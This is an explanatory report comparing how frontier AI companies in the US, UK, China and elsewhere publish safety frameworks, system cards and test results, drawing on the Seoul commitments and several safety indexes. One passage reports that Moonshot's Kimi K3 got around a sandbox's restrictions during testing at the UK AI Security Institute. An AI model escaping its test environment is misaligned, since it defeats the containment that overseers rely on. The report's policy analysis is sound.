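# Extending AI safety reporting to frontier companies outside the United States and United Kingdom

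## What AI companies publish about safety, and how the practice began

In AI safety reporting, a developer publishes how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A few companies in the United States and one in London began doing this voluntarily in 2023. Governments have since pressed others to do the same, and the European Union and California have made part of it a legal requirement. Most leading developers outside the United States and United Kingdom, especially those in China, still publish much less.

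### The basic terms

Safety reporting concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the models close behind them. A general-purpose model can write code, answer a chemistry question and translate a contract, while a narrow one does a single job such as playing chess. As newer models become more capable, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may now be far behind.

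A severe risk is a possibility of mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Anthropic (2023), the American developer of the Claude models, gave rough figures for such harm: thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Only a minority of developers include other harms, such as large-scale discrimination, in the documents that cover severe risks, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

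Developers run dangerous-capability tests to check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers might compare the model's answers to hard biology questions with experts' answers. They might also give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and see how much better the first group does.

A result like that means little unless someone has decided beforehand what would count as alarming. Developers therefore set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, gives an example from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could enable a person with only introductory biology experience to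 develop a biological weapon.

The term "open-weight" matters a good deal outside the United States. It describes a model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer can't do these things to copies on other people's computers, so testing before release is more important for open-weight models.

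### Frameworks, system cards and incident reports

Developers report on safety in three main kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which severe risks a company tests for, what results would be intolerable, and what the company will do if it finds them. Most of the promises take an if-then form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. If a model reaches that threshold, the company promises to filter dangerous content automatically, check the users it exempts from the filters, pay people who find ways around them, and protect the model's weights from theft. Naver, the South Korean internet company, has a simpler scheme. It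 releases and monitors low-risk models, restricts or holds back models in which it has identified a risk, and does not release high-risk models.

A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. For example, OpenAI reported that before it added safeguards, its deep research tool was close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Readers learn of such a finding from the card, but they need the framework to know what the company should do in response.

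Incident reports describe real cases in which a model failed, or someone misused it, in a potentially harmful way. If a company discovered that a user had got its model to attack a hospital's network, its report would give the date and explain what the model did, how staff noticed and what they changed. Such reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

### The first policies

In July 2023 seven companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, among them a promise to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. None of the eight commitments dealt with thresholds. That idea came from ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group asked developers to state five things:

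- limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to go on building more capable models;
- the protections they had in place;
- how they would catch early warning signs;
- how they would respond, including whether they were prepared to pause;
- how outsiders could check that they kept their word.

ARC Evals expected the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would pause if tests found danger and continue if they did not. The idea depended on accurate tests, as the group admitted, and the science of testing was very new. ARC Evals also did not think voluntary policies would be enough, and saw them as practice for regulation.

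Anthropic, advised by ARC Evals, was the first company to adopt such a policy, dated September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

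Meanwhile the British government was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in early November. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists them: "responsible capability scaling" (the government's name for policies like Anthropic's), testing, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labelling of AI-generated material, research on risks, misuse prevention, and controls on training data.

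The request went to seven companies, according to a 2023 forum post by So8res, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were American. Google DeepMind was based in London but had had an American parent since Google bought DeepMind in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Six of the seven published their policies on October 27, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and the government later added Inflection's policy to its list.

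The Bletchley attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes Alibaba and Tencent from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. None of them had received the request, and the first official round of safety reporting left out every developer based outside the United States and Britain. The government explained in its companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, that it was concentrating on the organisations with the highest risks.

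It also led to the first public comparison of the companies' policies. Before the end of the month, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers scored six companies against a list of 42 good practices, which the government had published on the same day as the companies' policies. A policy received two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet, and none for each it failed to meet. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

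The reasons companies lost points are more useful than the ranking. Only Anthropic had published a capability-scaling policy; OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still writing theirs, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's unfinished one. Meta lost points mainly on protecting weights and preventing misuse, which the reviewers connected to its strong support for open release. Anthropic seemed to have misread the question on data as covering only users' data. Every company met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded it too loosely. The reviewers acknowledged that they had graded quickly and were assessing what companies had written. They could do this only because six companies had publicly answered the same questions.

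### The Seoul commitments

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, brought in companies from more countries. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in early 2025. The text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs and is available in full in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents.

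Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They also consider, as appropriate, the results of tests by independent evaluators and governments.

Under paragraph II, companies state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They explain how they chose those thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close their models are to crossing them. They may define a threshold by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will find and apply mitigations, such as changes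 to a model's behavior or better security for unreleased weights.

The strongest promise is in paragraph IV. Companies set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and they go ahead only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. Each company makes this assessment itself, and no outside body has to agree with it. In paragraphs V and VI, companies commit to keep investing in these measures and to assign people and resources to them.

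Paragraph VII covers public transparency and allows two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the fuller detail with trusted actors, including its home government, which for a signatory headquartered in China is the Chinese government. A company could therefore publish little, give its government much more and fairly claim to have met the paragraph, and readers abroad would struggle to tell whether it had. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and frameworks.

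The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including public reporting on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of their models. This is close to a promise of system cards, though looser than the promise of a framework. The text has no similar promise for incident reports. It applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company behind the leaders could argue that it has no obligations yet.

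Four more companies signed later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names all 20. More than half are American.

| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind in London), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
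| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Alibaba and Tencent, which both attended the Bletchley summit, are not signatories. Not every signatory has kept the central promise to publish a framework. METR had counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025.

### What publication can and cannot do

The argument for publishing is that it lets outsiders compare companies, criticise them and hold them to what they wrote. When the Seoul commitments came out, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, predicted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Governments need this help too, since Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers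 have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks.

Publishing a safety policy does not prove that a company acts safely. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledges by 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own public disclosures up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights. The researchers acknowledge that some of those companies may guard their weights well without disclosing it, so a low score does not necessarily mean neglect. They were more worried that a company could get credit for a public pledge without changing anything, and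 the White House had set up no way to check.

Frameworks have much the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own, and no standardised external audits.

A company can also rewrite its policy. Anthropic's original framework included a commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision the most significant so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is in tension with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. However, the signatories had also agreed that their approaches might change if they explained the changes publicly,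 which Anthropic did.

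## Measuring the gap: which companies publish and which do not

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety policy and whether it released test results with a model, but they cannot easily tell whether the company follows its policy. On average, American companies publish more than companies elsewhere. How much more depends on which documents and companies researchers include and how they treat unclear cases.

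### Frameworks among the Seoul signatories

The simplest measure is the share of Seoul signatories that have published a safety framework. All 20 companies promised to publish one, so this measure compares each company with its own commitment. The table sorts the signatories by headquarters and shows which 12 had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's public index.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not published one |
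|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | none | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | none |
| France | 1 | none | Mistral AI |

Nine of the 11 American signatories (82%) had published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere (33%). Britain has no row because Google DeepMind is counted under Google.

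IBM and Samsung are hard to classify. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, but METR does not regard the summary as a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or household appliance. On-device models are usually far smaller than frontier models, so a policy for them may not address the risks the Seoul commitments cover. METR lists both companies apart from the 12, and the table does the same. Counting both documents would make the shares 91% and 44% and narrow the gap by about two points. Counting only Samsung's would still leave a gap of more than 35 points.

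With so few companies, a single publication changes the figures a lot. An earlier version of METR's index listed NVIDIA as having no framework, which put the American share at eight of 11. One more framework from outside the United States would raise that group's share by 11 percentage points. Still, chance does not explain the gap very well. If the 12 frameworks were distributed at random among the 20 signatories, the American companies would have nine or more only about 4% of the time.

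The count is now a year old. Zhipu AI, since renamed Z.ai, and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It is less certain whether 01.AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Samsung had published one by then. If all four had, the share outside the United States would have been seven of nine, or 78%, slightly below the American share of the previous December. If none had, it would have stayed at 33%.

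Z.ai's missing framework is awkward because the company advertises that it signed the Seoul commitments. According to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), its investor prospectus points out that it was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The article also cites an accountability tracker that found no evidence that Z.ai had carried out any of the five main parts of the commitments by the February 2025 deadline.

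The Seoul count also leaves out companies that never signed, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which had published a framework by June 2026. Adding both to the December count would lower the share outside the United States to three of 11, or 27%. A fair version would also have to add American companies that did not sign, such as Apple. Counting only signatories probably makes Chinese companies look better than they are, because it omits some of China's largest developers.

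### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

A count of frameworks ignores everything else that a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more ground in its index. It chose nine companies, mostly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, while making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas:

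- risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests and testing by outsiders;
- current harms, which includes safety benchmarks and real incidents;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and could weight some indicators more heavily than others. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero.

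| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
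| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five companies based in the United States and Britain average 1.78, roughly a C-. The three Chinese companies and Mistral average 0.64, roughly a D-. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, account for most of the difference. They average 2.32, while Meta and xAI average 0.99, not far above the Chinese and French companies.

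The two groups also overlap, because xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem, and notes that the three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe. That conclusion fits safety in general better than it fits reporting. xAI scores lower than the two Chinese companies mainly because of its F for current harms, where reviewers criticised the reported use of its Grok model to make sexual images of children. In risk assessment and safety frameworks, xAI is slightly ahead of both Chinese companies, and in information sharing all three have a D.

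Those three areas are the closest to safety reporting. Converting the letter grades back into points gives the American and British companies an average of about 2.0 across them and the other four about 0.4. That gap of about 1.6 points is wider than the 1.15-point gap in overall scores. All five American and British companies had published a safety framework, and none of the other four had. However, the index does not cover Naver, G42 or Cohere, the three companies from other countries that appear in METR's list of published frameworks. Including them would have reduced the contrast.

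Chinese regulation raised some of the Chinese companies' grades. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks even though neither has one. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect the rules they work under in China, and it gave reviewers a summary of those rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western practices alone. In the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

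Between the two editions, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F and Z.ai from a D to a D-, while Alibaba stayed at a D-. xAI also fell from a D to an F, and Meta rose from a D to a D+.

#### Who answered the survey

In April 2026 the institute emailed each company a 35-question survey about topics that companies often leave out of their public documents, such as whistleblowing policies and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, which had responded to every previous edition after the first. Four of the five American and British companies took part, compared with one of the other four.

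A company that ignores the survey can lose marks because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and because the company misses a chance to tell reviewers about unpublished practices. Z.ai took that chance, and the institute describes it as more transparent than the other Chinese companies.

#### Voluntary commitments

The index also records whether each company takes part in three international arrangements: the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The EU code is voluntary, and providers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act. The Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire, run by the OECD, in which companies report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

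| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed, but no framework published | No public position | No report |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public position | No report |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | No report |
| Mistral | Signed, but no framework published | Signed | No report |

The institute notes beside the three Chinese entries for Hiroshima that the companies are not based in a G7 country. That explanation does not apply to Mistral, since France is a member. Mistral's record is unusual in the table because it signed two sets of safety commitments but came last in the index.

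Not all American companies take part either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted substantive Hiroshima reports, but Meta and xAI submitted none. Meta also declined to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

One indicator has little to do with reporting. The institute records whether anyone at a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed it, and no leader of the other eight companies did. Someone who disagrees with the statement would not want endorsements of it to affect a company's information-sharing grade, although the effect is probably small.

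The scores need caution for other reasons too. Reviewers worked mainly from public documents, and the institute admits that it is hard to tell a secretive company from one whose safety work is poor. It could not verify companies' claims about themselves. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing. A different panel might not reproduce even the gap between those two and xAI, though it would almost certainly reproduce the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

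### Test results for Chinese models

A company can publish a framework and then say little about the models it releases, or publish test results without any framework. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported how often Chinese developers publish results for particular models. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

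| Published safety results | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result tied to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases in the first row include the nine in the second. Another 13 releases are not in the table, presumably because they came with some statement about safety that did not count as a result.

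Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results. SemiAnalysis first recorded each model's release date and licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A document counted only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model's harmful or toxic output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count.

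This definition covers a broad range of subjects. A model with a published toxicity score would qualify even if its developer had said nothing about biological weapons, so far fewer than 31 releases may include results on severe risks. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful than the 3.6% for judging reporting on severe risks, because it does not depend on how many minor models a company releases. It is also consistent with the index, which gave all three Chinese companies an F for risk assessment.

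Only nine of the 31 releases had published results by the day of launch, and results for most of the others apparently came later. Late results are least useful for open-weight models, which their developers cannot withdraw.

The 3.6% figure is a poor guide to how carefully Chinese companies treat their most important models. SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and it did not apply a flagship's result to the model's other sizes and versions. This rule is defensible because a smaller or modified version may behave differently from the one the developer tested. But under this rule, a company that tests its flagship thoroughly and then releases many variants will have a low percentage.

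A count of releases cannot replace a count of major launches, because one launch can include several versions of a model. If, hypothetically, each flagship came with nine smaller or specialised versions, the 857 releases would represent about 86 flagships. If each of the 31 results also belonged to a different flagship, 36% of flagships would have a published result, ten times the reported share. The true figure might be very different. Companies also differ in how they name sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the companies' percentages to rank them by safety.

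The starting date also lowers the figure. The period begins in 2021, two years before any company had published a safety framework, so it includes models released when safety reporting was uncommon everywhere.

SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with its 3.6%, which is the most serious limit on using the study to measure an international gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, as Reuters noted. But American companies also release small and experimental models, and if all of these were counted under the same rules, the companies' percentage might be lower than their reputation suggests.

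#### Tests that the public cannot see

A company that publishes no result may still have tested its model. According to Arab48, DeepSeek states in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis could not count such a statement because it gives no result for a particular model.

Outside organizations also test some companies' models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute with links to the Chinese state, published evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models, but most of its reported results do not name the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers can learn little from these unnamed results about whether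 a specific model is dangerous. Still, the tests are evidence that companies that publish less do not always have less-tested models.

Company practice can also change between yearly counts. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would release its GLM-5.3 model in stages because people might use it for cyberattacks. Customers of its coding services got the model first. Selected security partners would test it next, followed by wider access through Z.ai's servers, and the company would release the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Z.ai also published scores for how well the model finds and exploits software flaws. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had openly staged a release for safety reasons. The announcement came too late to be included in the Future of Life Institute's evidence. It also wouldn't add to a count of frameworks, since a plan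 for releasing one model is not a standing policy.

### How much depends on the home country

Of the three measurements, only the Seoul count and the index compare companies across countries. In both, companies outside the United States and Britain publish much less on average. Home country accounts for roughly half of the variance in the index's nine overall scores, judging by the difference between the American and British companies and the other four. Nearly all of the remaining variance is among the American and British companies, whose scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, while the other four score between 0.33 and 0.88.

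A comparison of nine hand-picked companies cannot show that location causes the difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of the most capable models, and they have published frameworks since the practice began. Either fact might explain part of their lead. A fairer comparison would match companies with similar models, budgets and policies on open weights, but there are too few frontier developers to do this well.

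Some documents are rare everywhere. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed specification of how their models should behave. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, and neither had DeepSeek or Mistral. Future of Life Institute reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials on its current flagship model to measure how much it helped people cause harm.

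None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had one six months later. Of the six signatories based outside the United States and China, three had published one. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea each had one company that published a framework and one that did not, so in at least those two countries the choice depended on something other than nationality.

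## Why companies elsewhere publish less, and why it matters

Companies in the same country have made different choices about publishing, so it may be possible to persuade a company to publish more. Whether that is worth the effort depends partly on how capable the unreported models are. Most of the evidence on their capabilities comes from China.

### How close Chinese models are to the leaders

In June 2026, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model plans and carries out many steps on its own. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that month that the United States was only six to nine months ahead.

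Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, followed in July with Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

So the size of the American lead changes from month to month. Some people doubt that China can close it. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that Chinese developers lack the most advanced chips and enough data. But K3 was just as capable after it fell in the rankings, and anyone could still download it.

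General rankings don't measure danger. A more direct sign came in August, when K3 got around the restrictions of a sandbox, or isolated test environment, at the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. American models have done similar things.

Any dangers these models pose will not stay in China. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so a system that governs only Western developers would not cover them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that people in the United States use them too.

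### What silence does to the companies that publish

A developer that tests carefully and promises restraint may fear that a silent rival is doing neither. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of this problem developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two developers choose whether to race or pause, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these values, both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In another case, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will carry on. Credible news about a rival's safety work would be most useful in that last case, although a report that the rival wrote about itself might not be credible enough.

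American companies have already made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior.

This is weaker evidence about reporting than it appears, because the companies' closest competitors are mostly one another and the pledges concerned pausing rather than publishing. All four companies, along with xAI, kept publishing and added detail to their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. Chinese companies' silence may give American companies an excuse to promise less, but it hasn't stopped them from publishing. The better reason for wider reporting is that people everywhere are using models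 whose developers have not said how dangerous those models are.

### Whether only the leaders need to report

There is a reasonable case for exempting companies that trail the leaders from safety reporting. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, so testing those models can give everyone else early warning, and thorough testing is expensive for a small company. Some observers also think the gap is large. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind to threaten them.

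But followers catch up, and if Sacks was right, Chinese developers will match the best American models of June 2026 between December 2026 and March 2027. Those American models alarmed governments. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days.

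A month later, Moonshot said that K3's performance approached Fable's. Artificial Analysis rated K3 slightly lower, as comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Business Standard. Neither comparison shows whether K3 is as good at hacking as Fable. A published dangerous-capability test of K3 would help answer that question, but Anthropic's tests of its own models can't, because models with similar general scores may have very different training and safeguards. The US government could order Anthropic to suspend Fable, but nobody can recall copies of K3.

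A harder objection is that publishing a bad result might help attackers choose which open-weight model to download. That risk is a reason to test before releasing the weights and to leave dangerous details out of the report, but it's a weak reason to skip the test.

The argument that only the leading companies need to report is right about companies that are far behind, because they have little to report. It does not apply to a company whose latest model is about as capable as one that the leaders thought needed safeguards, whatever the company's rank.

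### Possible causes

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account of Chinese developers' attitudes. It describes what contributors to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis saw and heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Much of the account comes from unnamed people, some of whom would benefit from looser American restrictions. A cause found only in China also cannot explain why Mistral, a French company, has no framework.

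#### Safety as compliance with the state

Chinese labs generally treat safety as a regulatory obligation rather than a research priority, according to Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors. They follow the rules and already find them burdensome. Those rules have mostly concerned information security and political content, so a company can comply without publishing anything about biological weapons or loss of control. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said that, as a strategy for highly advanced AI, this deference to regulators is "complete passivity".

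Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security and has often referred to social stability. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a strong similarity between these commitments and international efforts on frontier AI, while the China Media Project (2025) considered them a perfect example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western views.

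Officials, at least, have moved towards the international meaning. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in a Chinese standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A government white paper on arms control called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Paul Triolo, another of the Asia Society contributors, also thought Chinese views on safety had matured a great deal since the 2025 conference.

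The compliance explanation could still be right, because officials can worry about loss of control while companies wait for instructions. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months until the regulator had finished its rules, so they would probably also follow an instruction to publish. Mistral operates under different rules and must have other reasons for publishing less.

#### Too little computing power and staff

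Several people at the conference told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because a lab that is short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones.

People who want more chips have an interest in making this argument, and some labs are well funded. Moonshot, which is backed by Alibaba and Tencent, was seeking $2 billion in mid-2026 at a valuation of about $30 billion. Alibaba itself is one of China's largest technology companies, and it had no framework either. Writing a framework takes some expertise but hardly any computing power, so scarcity is a poor explanation for not having one, though it might explain thin test results.

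Safety staffing may be improving. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

#### Open-weight release

A developer can't keep many of the promises in a typical safety framework once it has released a model's weights. Its main safeguard if a test goes badly is to withhold the weights, and a company whose business depends on open release may not want to commit to that in advance. DeepSeek intends to remain open-weight, and leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models. Tech Policy Press concluded that officials in Beijing had found the risk tolerable when models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were released openly.

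Open release makes a framework harder to write, but not impossible. Meta has published one despite its long support for open weights. Z.ai planned to finish its safety tests of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, which is the main commitment such a framework would need to include. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed and still had no framework.

#### The belief that a follower adds no new risk

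A company that thinks its models are behind may see nothing to report, and it can cite the wording of the Seoul commitments as an excuse. Chinese developers also seem less preoccupied with the most dramatic risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, described them in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* as more interested in practical applications than in AI that rapidly improves itself. Mistral fits this explanation well. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

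The evidence is indirect because it consists of observations about attitudes, not companies' stated reasons for staying silent. The belief that a company is too far behind to need testing is also hard to reconcile with the advertising. Moonshot, for example, claims to approach Fable's performance.

#### Commercial secrecy and fear of sanctions

Some companies publish less about the dangers of their models even though they give the models away and share much of their technical work. General secrecy doesn't convincingly explain this, but they may have reasons to keep quiet about dangers in particular.

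The main complaint at the Shanghai conference was about American export controls and the US entity list, which restricts what American companies can supply to listed organisations. The most frequent request was to remove companies from such lists. A published finding that a model could help attack a power grid might strengthen the case for adding its developer to the entity list. A detailed account of testing and training could also draw attention to where the developer got its chips, since Graylin reports that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on international hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

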